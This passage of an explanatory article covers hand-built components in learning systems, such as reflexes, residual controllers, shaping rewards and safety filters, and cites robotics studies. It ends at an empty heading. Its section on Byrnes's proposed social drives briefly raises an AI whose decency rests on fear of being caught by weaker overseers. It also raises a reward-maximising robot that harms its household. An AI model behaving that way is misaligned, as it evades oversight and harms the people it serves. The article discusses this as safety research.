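# Hand-designed components in learned AI systems: when they help and when they do harm

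## What is a built-in component, and where can it be attached?

A built-in component is a part of a learning system whose behaviour a designer fixes by hand. Examples are an obstacle-avoidance rule in a robot and a bonus that a game-playing program receives for a desired move. The learner is the part that training changes, usually a neural network. Engineers add built-in components to shorten training, to prevent accidents, or to supply part of the answer they already know so that the machine doesn't have to learn it. These components sometimes help, but sometimes they are useless or disrupt what the learner would otherwise have learned.

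Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated pairs of small wheeled robots in a walled arena. A dark circle somewhere on the floor stands for food, and a robot can detect it only by driving over it. A neural network steers each robot, and the only score is the share of time the robots spend on the food. In some versions, each robot also has a hand-written rule that turns it away from the nearest obstacle. The rule keeps the robot off the walls, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid them, which should save time. But while the rule controls the wheels, the network's output has no effect on them, so the final score reflects both the rule and the network. The built-in rules lowered performance in this experiment.

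### The vocabulary of learning

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. "If the left sensor reads high, turn right" is a very small policy. A person can write a policy, or training can produce one, and the food-seeking robot has both kinds.

A reward is the number an agent receives after each action, for example 1 for every moment on the food and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the agent to increase its long-run total reward, called the return. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ just below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the discount favours the quicker route.

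The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. A robot heading for the food from 5 cm away and a robot in the far corner both receive zero reward now, but the nearer robot's situation has a higher value. Agents can learn values from experience by small corrections. After a step from situation s to situation s′ with reward r, a common method adds a fraction η of the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s) to the old estimate V(s). If the old estimate is 0.2, the estimate for the next situation is 0.8, the reward is 0 and η = 0.1, the new estimate is about 0.26. Here s′ is the situation the robot actually reached, even if a hand-written rule took over the wheels and drove it there, so the learned value then describes the policy and the rule together.

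Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. A robot might start by turning at random, find the food by luck, and gradually come to favor the turns that led to it.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The network in Montes-Gonzalez's robots has 1,768 weights. It takes 17 numbers as input, including eight distance readings and three floor readings, and outputs four, including the speeds of the two wheels.

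Gradient training calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises it. If increasing a weight by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.02, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.05 the weight goes up by 0.1. A weight that doesn't affect the score has a slope of zero, which can easily happen when a built-in rule stops the network's output from reaching the motors. Montes-Gonzalez instead used an evolutionary method, which also counts as training but needs no gradients. It scores 48 sets of weights, keeps the ten best, fills the other places with randomly altered offspring of the best 25, and repeats this for 150 generations.

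Learning methods also differ in whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods use only data that the current policy has just generated, while off-policy methods can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations and older versions of the policy. If the network outputs "straight on" but the avoidance rule turns the robot left, an off-policy method can record "left" and learn what turning left leads to. An on-policy method finds this step harder to use because the current policy did not choose to turn left. If the program records "straight on" instead, the network gets credit or blame for a move the robot never made.

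### Four places of attachment

A designer can attach a built-in component to the path from observation to action, to the reward, to the structure of the network, or to the inside of an already trained model. A more detailed classification in *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also includes the agent's inputs and the simulator it trains in as places to put prior knowledge.

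**The action path.** A reflex is a component that produces a fixed action when a given signal appears. An arbitration rule then sets how much the reflex and the learner each contribute. In the simplest rule, the final action is m × (reflex's action) + (1 − m) × (learner's action), where m lies between 0 and 1. With m = 1, the reflex has full control. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing reflex. When a robot gets stuck, a fixed escape action replaces the network's output for several frames of the simulation. A base controller is a ready-made policy that always runs, and the learner adds corrections to its output. For example, a walking robot might start with a crude hand-written gait and learn only the adjustments. A safety filter comes last, passing safe actions through unchanged and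 replacing unsafe ones before the machine carries them out.

Animal reflexes illustrate a limit on all built-in components. A mouse runs when a dark blob expands in its upper field of view, which often means a bird is diving at it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that this reflex needs its own detector. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent dark blobs, and cannot wire those neurons to the legs. An engineer has the same difficulty, because a hand-written rule can respond much more easily to a distance reading, whose meaning the engineer knows beforehand, than to a concept that the network will form at some unknown place during training.

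**The reward.** The designer changes what training encourages and leaves the agent's actions alone. The agent receives r + b instead of r, where b is a hand-written bonus or penalty. If b is meant to guide learning towards the real goal, it is called a shaping reward. For example, the food-seeking robot could receive a small bonus for every centimetre it moves towards the food. Montes-Gonzalez gave no bonus of this kind, and none for signalling, because he wanted to know whether communication would arise without one. Some bonuses aren't tied to a particular action the designer wants. Murphy describes an exploration bonus, which is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. Unlike a reflex, a reward component acts only through training, so the designer can delete it once training stops without changing how the finished policy behaves.

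An inductive bias is anything in a system's design that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Designers can deliberately build one into the structure of a network. Banerjee and colleagues cite Hamiltonian neural networks, whose structure makes them respect exact conservation laws. They contrast such hard constraints with soft ones, which add a penalty to the training objective when the network's output breaks a physical law. The network can still break the law if doing so fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. A milder intervention is to give the learner a hand-computed input. In one cruise-control system they review, the designers supplied a "jam-avoiding distance" calculated from desired speeds and accelerations, and the resulting controller had fewer collisions and kept more even gaps between vehicles.

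A designer can also add a component inside a network that is already trained. The rest of the network has adapted to the signals it used to receive, so the addition may disrupt it. One precaution is a zero-initialised gate. If h is the signal at some point in the network and n(h) is the new component's output, the modified network passes on h + g × n(h), where g starts at zero. The component therefore has no effect at first, and further training can raise g if that improves the result.

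### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A built-in component helps if the system learns faster with it or ends up better at the intended task. It makes no difference if the system would learn the task just as fast and just as well without it. It does harm if the system ends up worse at the task or acquires a goal or habit that the designer did not intend.

Telling these apart takes more than one comparison. The experimenter trains one agent with the component and another without it, and then tests each agent both ways. Take a reflex in a food-seeking robot, with invented scores for the share of time on the food:

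| | Tested with the reflex | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reflex | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Trained without it | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The reflex raises the score from 0.60 to 0.70 as long as it stays in place. But when it is removed, the agent that trained with it drops to 0.30, half the score of an agent that never had it. This is dependence, meaning that the learner performs well only while the built-in component is present. Adding the reflex to an agent that trained without it gives a score of 0.65, so half of the gain was available with no risk to what the network learned.

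Two versions can also reach similar final scores at different speeds, so the experimenter needs to record performance throughout training. The runs need repeating too. Three of Montes-Gonzalez's runs with the network alone, under identical conditions, reached similar scores by different strategies, one of which did not use the signal. He ran each version with hand-set reflex priorities only once, which is weak evidence for a comparison, but he ran the version with evolved priorities three times.

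Testing the component without a learner is also useful, because a good joint score may be due entirely to the component. Hallawa, Born and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Evo-RL* on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their built-in component was an instinct, which came from simulated evolution rather than a designer but was fixed once an agent was born. They compared instinct alone, learning alone and the two together, each with a budget of 60,000 evaluations, and withheld all feedback in up to half of the situations an agent could meet. Learning alone got worse as more situations went without feedback, while the combination still solved the problem in most cases. In any situation that the instinct covered, the agent carried out the instinctive action and learned nothing. If someone later removed the instinct, the agent would have little to fall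 back on in those situations, so the good joint scores are not evidence that the learner could manage by itself.

### Two design traditions

The classic case for building behaviour by hand comes from robotics. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system into levels of competence. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and higher levels build maps and make plans. The engineer builds and debugs level 0 first, then never alters it. Each new layer can read data from the layers below and suppress their signals with its own. The lower layers keep running, so the robot still does something sensible if a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time. Nothing in the system learns. Level 0, for instance, treats every point that the sonar detects as the source of a repulsive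 force, which falls off with the square of the distance, and moves the robot according to the sum of these forces. Level 1 combines that sum with the heading on which the robot is wandering. Later designers borrowed the idea of a permanent avoidance layer for robots that do learn, but they often let it overrule the learner, whereas Brooks let higher layers overrule avoidance.

Researchers in the opposing tradition build in as little as possible and let the system learn the rest from data. Their best-known slogan is reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with enough computing power and data outperform hand-crafted details. Many in the field had accepted this by about 2020, according to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took the idea furthest in "Reward is enough". They reasoned that a kitchen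 robot that maximises cleanliness must acquire perception, memory and motor control, and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Designers would not need to program these abilities separately, but they would still have to write the reward.

Critics of pure learning tend to start from mistakes that an agent must not make even once. Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a rabbit that has never seen a wolf. If it has to find the right response by experiment, the first experiment kills it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, responds to the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot could do so by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, so the designer must tell it beforehand what it may not do. The rabbit example shows that an agent needs some knowledge before its first encounter with a danger, but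 it doesn't show that a person must write that knowledge as a rule, since a robot can crash a thousand times in a simulator without harm. Glukhov also concedes that if the constraints are too tight, they produce most of the behaviour and the learner contributes little.

### A proposal to program instincts

Byrnes wants to combine the two traditions, using the brain as his model. On his account, more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hard-coded circuits that trigger reflexes and, more importantly, send rewards to the part that learns. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he proposes two hand-written rewards to fill the role of those circuits in a future AI that learns as the brain does and matches human intelligence. "Sympathy Reward" is positive when the AI thinks that someone it regards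 as a friend feels pleasure, and negative when it thinks the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies the same rule when the friend is thinking about the AI itself. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's pain and to pick fights.

These are instincts attached to the reward, so they don't fix any particular behaviour. Byrnes warns that drives which make people kind may act differently in a machine without a human body or upbringing. He expects sympathy alone to go badly wrong, because an AI with no other drive might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval should counteract this, because in people it grows into pride in being honest and helpful and into respect for what others want. Even with both drives, he worries that the AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears or fail to extend it to humans, and that its desire for an outcome might gradually weaken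 its scruples about how to reach it. He also worries that human decency may depend partly on the chance of getting caught, which would be tiny for a machine far more powerful than anyone watching it. Byrnes thinks motives that withstand such an imbalance of power are possible but won't develop automatically, and he claims only that a plan along these lines might work.

Curiosity is also on his list of instincts. He thinks a learner needs a hard-coded drive for it early on, when it knows nothing. Designers can probably switch the drive off later, once the system has learned that seeking information is useful, which would make curiosity a temporary component. The case for all these drives rests on neuroscience and on analogy with people. Nobody can yet test them by training a system with and without them, because the kind of AI they are meant for does not exist.

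## When does a hand-written behaviour speed up learning?

An agent that starts with no knowledge must find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. A hand-written behaviour changes where the agent goes during this search, so it can shorten or lengthen the search. Both effects can be large, as the example of a simple corridor shows.

### A corridor with a built-in lean

An agent starts at one end of a corridor, and the only reward is at the other end, 20 steps away. A wall behind the starting point means the agent always steps forward from there. Everywhere else, it steps forward with probability p and back with probability 1 − p. An untrained agent is equally likely to step either way, so p = 0.5. A designer who knows where the goal is can build in a forward bias, so that p = 0.75. If the designer gets the direction wrong, the same bias makes p = 0.25.

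Let d(k) be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1. From the start this takes exactly one step, so d(0) = 1. From any later cell the agent spends one step, and with probability p it has then arrived. Otherwise it is in cell k − 1. It must first get back to cell k, which takes d(k − 1) steps on average, and then try again, which takes another d(k). So

d(k) = 1 + (1 − p) × [d(k − 1) + d(k)],

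which rearranges to

d(k) = [1 + (1 − p) × d(k − 1)] / p.

The average time to reach the goal is the sum of d(0) to d(19).

| Chance of stepping forward | Recursion | Values of d(k) | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no lean) | d(k) = 2 + d(k − 1) | 1, 3, 5, 7 … 39 | 400 |
| 0.75 (right lean) | d(k) = 4/3 + d(k − 1)/3 | 1, 1.67, 1.89, 1.96 … 2 | about 38.5 |
| 0.25 (wrong lean) | d(k) = 4 + 3 × d(k − 1) | 1, 7, 25, 79 … 3.5 billion | about 5.2 billion |

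With the right lean, the agent needs at most two steps on average to advance one cell, so the total number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. Without a lean, the total grows with the square of the length, and with the wrong lean it roughly triples with every extra cell. The right lean therefore helps more when the reward is further away. It makes the agent about ten times faster than with no lean in this corridor, and about twenty times faster in one of 40 steps.

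A lean can also slow the agent down even when it is right in most cells. Suppose it points forward in the first 15 cells and backward in the last five. The agent takes about 28.5 steps to cross the first 15 cells and about 1,440 to cross the last five, so it needs more than three times as many steps in total as an agent with no lean.

These figures cover only the time to the first reward. After that, the learner can learn from that reward and improve on the lean, since the shortest route takes 20 steps and the leaning agent still wastes almost half its moves.

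### Learning a correction to a base controller

Roboticists often combine a lean with learning by training corrections to a base controller, a method they call residual policy learning:

action = base controller's output + learned correction.

If a hand-written controller sets the gripper's forward speed to 0.6 and the learner adds 0.1, the gripper moves at 0.7. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), a human operator takes the place of the base controller. The paper's explanation for why the learner needs less training is similar to the one in the corridor example. The base biases exploration towards the situations it would visit itself, so the learner has less to search before it finds high reward.

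*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) was one of the two papers that introduced the method. (This is Tom Silver of MIT, not the Silver of "Reward is enough".) The designer first writes the base controller, which then stays fixed. A neural network learns a correction to the controller's output. The network's last layer of weights starts at zero, so its correction is zero in every situation and the robot begins by doing exactly what the base controller does.

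The next step protects that good start. The learner adjusts its correction using a second network, which estimates the value of each possible action. These estimates are wrong at first, and following them would make a good controller worse. Silver and colleagues therefore hold the robot's behaviour fixed and train only the value estimator until its error falls below a set threshold, then begin training the correction.

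The base controller can be any program, even one full of if-statements that has no gradient. Its output doesn't depend on the learner's weights, so changing a weight alters the action only through the learned correction. Training can therefore treat the base controller as part of the environment.

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with robot arms, five of them with hand-designed controllers. In those five, the robot had to move an object to a target and received a reward only when the object was there. In the two hook tasks, the object was out of reach, so the robot had to pick up a hook and use it to drag the object. The percentages are success rates.

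| Task | Why the base controller was imperfect | Base alone | Learning from scratch | Base plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | It planned quickly and coarsely | about 50% | nearly 100% | 100%, reaching 90% with a tenth of the data |
| Push a slippery block | Its designers tuned it for about five times the friction | about 45% | 100% | 100%, and far better along the way |
| Pick up and place a block | Its movements were too strong and overshot | about 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly ten times less data |
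| Hook, noisy sensors | It needed exact positions | about 15% | almost none | about 80% |
| Hook, odd objects and hidden bumps | Its designers wrote it for a plain cube on a flat table | about 55% | almost none | just under 80% |

On the first three tasks, the base controller saved time, but learning from scratch eventually succeeded too. On the hook tasks, the learner needed the controller. In the version with bumps, the gripper never touched the hook without it, so the learner had no successes to learn from.

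Reaching the reward sooner explains only part of this. Silver and colleagues also trained a learner that used the base controller only for exploration. The base controller chose some of the actions, and the learner chose the rest by itself. This did better than learning from scratch but worse than adding a correction, and with noisy sensors it had barely begun to succeed after five million steps. They suggest that correcting the controller may be an easier problem than doing the whole task, which would explain why a controller that failed 85% of the time was still so useful. The controller could find, grip and drag the hook in roughly the right way, and the learner had to fix the details.

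The precautions at the start didn't fully prevent a drop in success early in training, but success then recovered and passed the base controller's. Training the value estimator for longer made the drop smaller but hardly changed the total training time.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, independently tried the same idea on a real robot arm. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The hand-written controller moved the gripper to the gap, which is easy to program, while the learner handled contact and friction, which are hard to model. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and with the learner. When some blocks stood at an angle of 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the controller and learner together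 succeeded in 15. After about 8,000 samples, or three hours of training, the robot had learned to nudge the blocks into line.

Learning from scratch was slower on this task and led to worse final performance, both in simulation and on the real arm. It also moved the arm through a wider range of positions, which can damage equipment. The base controller therefore made training somewhat safer as well as faster, although the method doesn't guarantee safety.

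### What the learner can undo

If the learned correction has no limit, it can completely cancel a bad base controller. For example, if the best action is 0.9, the learner needs to output 0.3 when the base outputs 0.6, and 1.5 when the base outputs −0.6. Johannink and colleagues tested a simple case by adding a constant error and random noise to the robot's commands. In simulation, the hand-written controller alone got steadily worse as the constant error grew, but with the learned correction added, the return stayed roughly the same. Training on the real robot also worked without serious trouble.

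A learner that can cancel an error won't necessarily find out that it should. In this experiment the reward depended on the distance between the block and its goal, so the robot got useful information at every step. An agent with the wrong lean in the corridor gets none until it reaches the end. Its correction could cancel the lean, but the agent would have to wait about five billion steps for the first evidence that it should. An unlimited correction is therefore a good safeguard only when rewards are frequent.

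Limiting the learned correction to a hand-written behaviour can put the best action out of reach. Suppose the hand-written behaviour outputs 0.6 and the best action is 0.9, but the correction must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The robot can then reach at most 0.8, and more training won't remove the remaining error of 0.1. When the best action is out of reach, the remaining error is its distance from the hand-written action, minus the limit. How much this matters depends on the task. A gripper that moves slightly too slowly arrives a little late, but one that squeezes slightly too weakly drops the object every time.

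Designers accept this drawback because random corrections can ruin a delicate task. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks such as inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance. A learner that tries large corrections almost never succeeds at such a task, and if the only reward is for success, it learns nothing. The method keeps each correction between −α and α, where the designer chooses α. The robot starts training with the base policy alone, and the chance that it adds the correction at any given step then rises linearly to 1.

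Yuan and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks with two kinds of base policy, and in most cases the robot succeeded nearly every time. It also kept the base policy's smooth movements, whereas learning from scratch produced jerky ones. They assume that the base already makes reasonable progress, and say that a very poor one isn't worth improving. This makes sense, because choosing a small α means assuming that the base is never wrong by more than α. The right value varies a lot, and researchers who later tuned the method to compare it with their own tried values from 0.05 to 0.5.

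### Correcting the base only where it is unsure

*Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) limits where the learner may act instead of how much it may change. At each step the program estimates how uncertain the base policy is. The robot carries out the base policy's action unchanged if the uncertainty is below a threshold τ, and adds the learner's correction if it is above.

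The threshold shrinks during training according to τ = U × e^(−t/D), where U is the starting value, t is the number of steps and D is a constant that sets how quickly τ shrinks. With D = 200,000, the value for one of the kitchen tasks, τ falls to 37% of U after 200,000 steps and to 5% after 600,000. The learner therefore corrects only the most doubtful situations at first, but can eventually correct any situation.

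The method used two measures of uncertainty, the distance from the current situation to the nearest one in the base policy's training data and the disagreement among several base policies trained for the same job. In simulated tasks such as lifting a block, moving a can and operating a kitchen, with five runs each, it matched or outperformed competing methods. With one of the two kinds of base policy, ordinary residual learning improved on the base policy only in the easiest of three tasks.

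Variations on the method show that the limit helps early in learning but becomes an obstacle if it stays in place. When τ stayed constant, the robot couldn't perform much better than the base. When τ shrank to a minimum above zero, success levelled off lower than when it shrank to zero. Shrinking τ too fast also did harm, because the learner explored so aggressively that its performance dropped and had trouble recovering.

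The method assumes that the base policy is right wherever it is confident. This assumption failed on two versions of the kitchen task, where the base had learned from recordings of people playing with the objects more or less at random. It had seen many situations without learning what to do in them. The robot failed to improve on the base when the method measured uncertainty by distance to the training data, but it did improve when the method used disagreement instead. As in the corridor whose last five cells lean backward, the base does the most damage where it is wrong and nothing signals the error.

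Neither measure carries over easily to a hand-written controller, which has no training data and usually exists in only one version. Its designer would have to write down where it can be trusted. This can be hard, as with Silver and colleagues' table with hidden bumps, where the robot's observations contained no information about the bumps.

### From hand-written bases to learned ones

The base policies in both 2025 studies were learned. A network first learned to imitate demonstrations of the task, then stayed fixed while a second, smaller network learned to correct it. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave three reasons to learn the base policy instead of writing it by hand. A hand-written controller usually needs exact positions for the objects, targets and obstacles, while a network can learn from camera images. People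 who can't program a controller can still steer a robot through a task. And demonstrations can cover tasks whose physics nobody can write down accurately. Johannink and colleagues had already named the first problem as a limitation, because their robot needed a carefully built camera system to measure the positions and angles of the blocks.

Alakuijala and colleagues chose base policies that succeeded about 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and trained a correction for each. They kept the base policy fixed and always added its action to the correction, to reduce the risk that further training would erase what the policy had learned from demonstrations. Success dropped little or not at all at the start of this training, which makes the method more practical for real machines.

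*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* has since applied the approach to a two-armed humanoid robot with 29 movable joints. Its method, ResFiT, freezes a policy learned from demonstrations and learns a correction for every time step, using a reward only for success. On the real robot, the success rate rose from 14–23% to about 64% with 15 to 76 minutes of robot data.

These results suggest that a base behaviour can speed up learning whether or not a person wrote it, but it has to reach the reward now and then, and its mistakes have to be ones that the learner can find and correct. A hand-written controller can meet both conditions, but demonstrations are often an easier way to meet them for tasks with cameras and many joints. For simple movements, a hand-written controller still makes sense because most robots come with one that can move the arm to a given point.

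Newer systems still use hand-written behaviour. A script produced the demonstrations for Alakuijala and colleagues' tasks with a simulated arm, and planning programs produced some of those that Yuan and colleagues used. The engineers' knowledge still reached the robot, but through a network that had imitated these demonstrations.

### Cues that attract or repel

A designer can also build in something much smaller than a base controller, such as an attraction to doors. Two navigation studies from 2026 took this idea from Pavlovian responses in psychology. A cue triggers a Pavlovian response because the cue predicts something good or bad, as when a dog salivates at the sound of a bell.

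In both studies, four simulated agents move through a walled area of 24 by 36 metres and try to locate a radio beacon. Doors and windows, which the researchers call gates, are good cues because they lead to places with a clear line of sight to the beacon. Areas without GPS are bad cues because an agent that doesn't know its own position can't measure the beacon's position well.

In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) built the cues into the rewards and directly into the choice of action. An agent gets a reward of 8 for entering a gate from a place without a clear line to the beacon, a penalty of 8 for entering an area without GPS, and a reward of 100 for finding the beacon. When the agent chooses an action, each action's score is its learned value, plus a bonus if it leads into a gate or minus a penalty if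 it leads into an area without GPS. This bonus or penalty equals the learned value of the agent's current position.

The agent turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum over all actions. With five actions and equal scores, each action has a 20% probability. If a gate adds 2 to one action's score, that action's probability rises to e²/(e² + 4), or about 65%. Adding 2 to all five scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the bonus has to depend on the action. The bonus favours one action, as in the corridor, but it applies only near a cue and has less influence as the learned values grow apart.

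Shan and colleagues compared agents with and without the cues, and with and without a planner that replays remembered steps to improve its estimates. Over 40 repetitions of 1,200 episodes each, the agents with both cues and planner stabilised first, after around 200 episodes. Agents with a planner but no cues also found the beacon, but their final routes touched the edge of the area without GPS. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the penalty spreading slowly through the learned values. The agents without cues therefore seem to have received the penalty too, in which case much of the difference would come from the direct bias on actions.

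The earlier study, *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026), used rewards of 5 and −5 and ran 60 repetitions of 2,400 episodes. Agents with cues became competent far earlier than agents without them, and agents without cues or a planner varied more from run to run. The planner started slowly because it first had to collect experience to plan with. The cues helped during that period, and the two together worked best.

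Both studies tested the cues in very favourable conditions. The beacon stood in one fixed place, and the gates led towards it. Shan and colleagues state that they assume the link between cue and outcome instead of having the agents learn it. The results show how much accurate cues help early in training, but not how an agent would cope with a gate that led to a dead end. The corridor results suggest that a misleading cue like that could set an agent back far more than an accurate one helps it.

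### A fear signal that prolonged life without teaching the task

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent a built-in warning of danger. The agent must walk along a pavement to a goal, and the episode ends if it steps into the road. Ordinary training includes no penalty for this, so the agent gets no direct sign that the road is bad. The researchers added a penalty that applies when the agent's situation resembles examples of danger. A network trained beforehand on 38 dangerous and 38 harmless examples detects the resemblance, so the agent can learn from the penalty without first being run over.

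One version of the detector used a single image, and another used a sequence of three, which can show the agent approaching the road. For the second version, the researchers also varied the threshold, which set how closely the sequence had to match the examples before the penalty applied. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Version | Average length of an episode | Average reward from the goal |
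|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 steps | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold | 135 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 steps | 0.001 |

The single-image version nearly halved the agent's survival time. Its detector gave at least a small penalty at every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly, which it could do by walking into the road. With sequences and a low or middle threshold, the agent survived 12% to 18% longer than without fear. With a high threshold, it survived for slightly less time, because few situations matched the examples closely enough to trigger the penalty.

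None of the versions learned the task to a useful degree. Sanchez and colleagues report that agents with a high threshold found the goal more often, but the average reward was still about 0.001, against 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. The fear signal, which acted only through the reward, made the agents more cautious but did not make the goal easier to find. Survival is a weak measure of progress, since an agent that never went near the road would last the full 150 steps without reaching the goal. A fear reflex that controls movement directly can have a stronger effect and keep the agent away from the goal altogether.

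## Does a hand-written override spoil what the agent learns underneath it?

An override can keep an agent out of danger from the first step of training, but the agent never observes what the blocked actions would have led to. The usual override in robotics is a safety filter. The harm it does depends mainly on how many safe actions it blocks and whether it stays in place after training.

### The smallest correction to an unsafe action

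Many filters change an unsafe action as little as possible. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use one for robots that choose a velocity at each step. The designer writes a function h that gives the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle or wall. Let v be the velocity that the learner proposes, and let a be an arrow of length 1 pointing straight away from that obstacle. The product a·v is the speed at which the gap grows, so it is negative when the robot is closing in. The filter accepts v if

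a·v ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach. If v breaks this rule, the robot carries out the nearest velocity that satisfies it:

v_safe = v + (−αh − a·v) × a.

Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from a wall and α is 1 per second, so it may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. The learner outputs a velocity of 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. Then a·v is −1, which is below the limit of −0.2, so the filter adds 0.8 m/s away from the wall. The robot then approaches the wall at 0.2 m/s and still moves along it at 0.5 m/s.

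The formula gives the answer without a numerical search, so it adds little computation to training. Yang and colleagues ran it in 4,096 simulated worlds at once.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter doesn't always limit how good an agent can become, though engineers have often assumed it does. The theorem concerns failures that must never happen, such as a collision.

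An agent can be doomed before it fails. A car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no policy can save it. Oh and colleagues therefore define the safe set as all the situations from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside this set. A perfect filter then meets two conditions:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the action it carries out is safe.
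- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The second condition makes the filter "least restrictive". Without it, a filter that locked the wheels of a parked car would count as perfect.

Let V be the highest return that any always-safe policy can earn. Suppose an agent trains with a perfect filter and learns a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with the filter on. By the theorem, this policy, run through the same filter, is always safe and earns at least V − ε. As training brings ε down to zero, the agent's return reaches V, so in the long run the filter does not reduce the return the agent can safely earn.

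The two conditions imply that the best return with the filter on equals V. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so that policy earns the same return as before, and the best return is at least V. The filter turns any other policy into a safe one by correcting its actions, so that policy can't earn more than V.

The comparison is with the best safe policy. An agent allowed to take risks can sometimes earn more reward, but a working filter would block those risks.

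Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or race around a circle inside a walled square. Over five runs of each task, the agents that trained with a filter matched or exceeded the final return of agents without one. On the circle task, one of the filters also made learning much faster. Driving fast on the circle brings the car close to the walls, so an agent without a filter spends much of its training crashing. Learning sped up less on the pillar task, where the shortest route was often safe anyway.

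### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that someone has built a perfect filter. Calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and the simulated car supplies more than 40 observations, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version used a network's estimate of whether the car was safe, and it let some violations through. Another simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can easily reach a safe state by stopping, and the simulation could check that it would stop in time, so this version had no violations.

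In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much an imperfect filter reduces performance on a problem small enough to solve exactly. An object slides along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units out. The learner controls the object's acceleration, which has an upper limit. The exact filter takes this limit into account, whereas the simplified one treats the object as if it could change speed instantly. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

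| Controller | Return | Safe starts that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, found by mathematics | −219.37 | 100% |
| Learner trained with the exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learner trained with the simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Learner trained with the simplified filter, bold setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the learner came within 0.03 of the best possible return, as the theorem predicts. The cautious setting of the simplified filter blocked useful actions and lowered the return. The bold setting let the object move too fast to brake in time, and the return was higher because the object left the safe zone.

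Another assumption is that every episode starts in the safe set. A robot that someone has just shoved may be outside it, where no action is safe and a filter that looks for the nearest safe action can't find one. Zhang and colleagues' filter instead moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of an area reserved for people. After a push, the robot stayed out of the area in 85% of episodes, against 22% without a filter. When it couldn't both stay upright and keep clear of the area, it often fell away from the area. A well-tuned simplified filter also reached about 85%, so the new filter's advantage was mainly in the episodes where every method failed, and even there it was modest compared with the variation between episodes.

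The theorem also requires that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change. Rain on the road breaks this condition, and so does improving the filter during training. Finally, the agent must use the same filter after training. Many designers would like to remove the filter at that point, because it needs computing power and accurate sensors on the finished robot.

### An agent that fails without its filter

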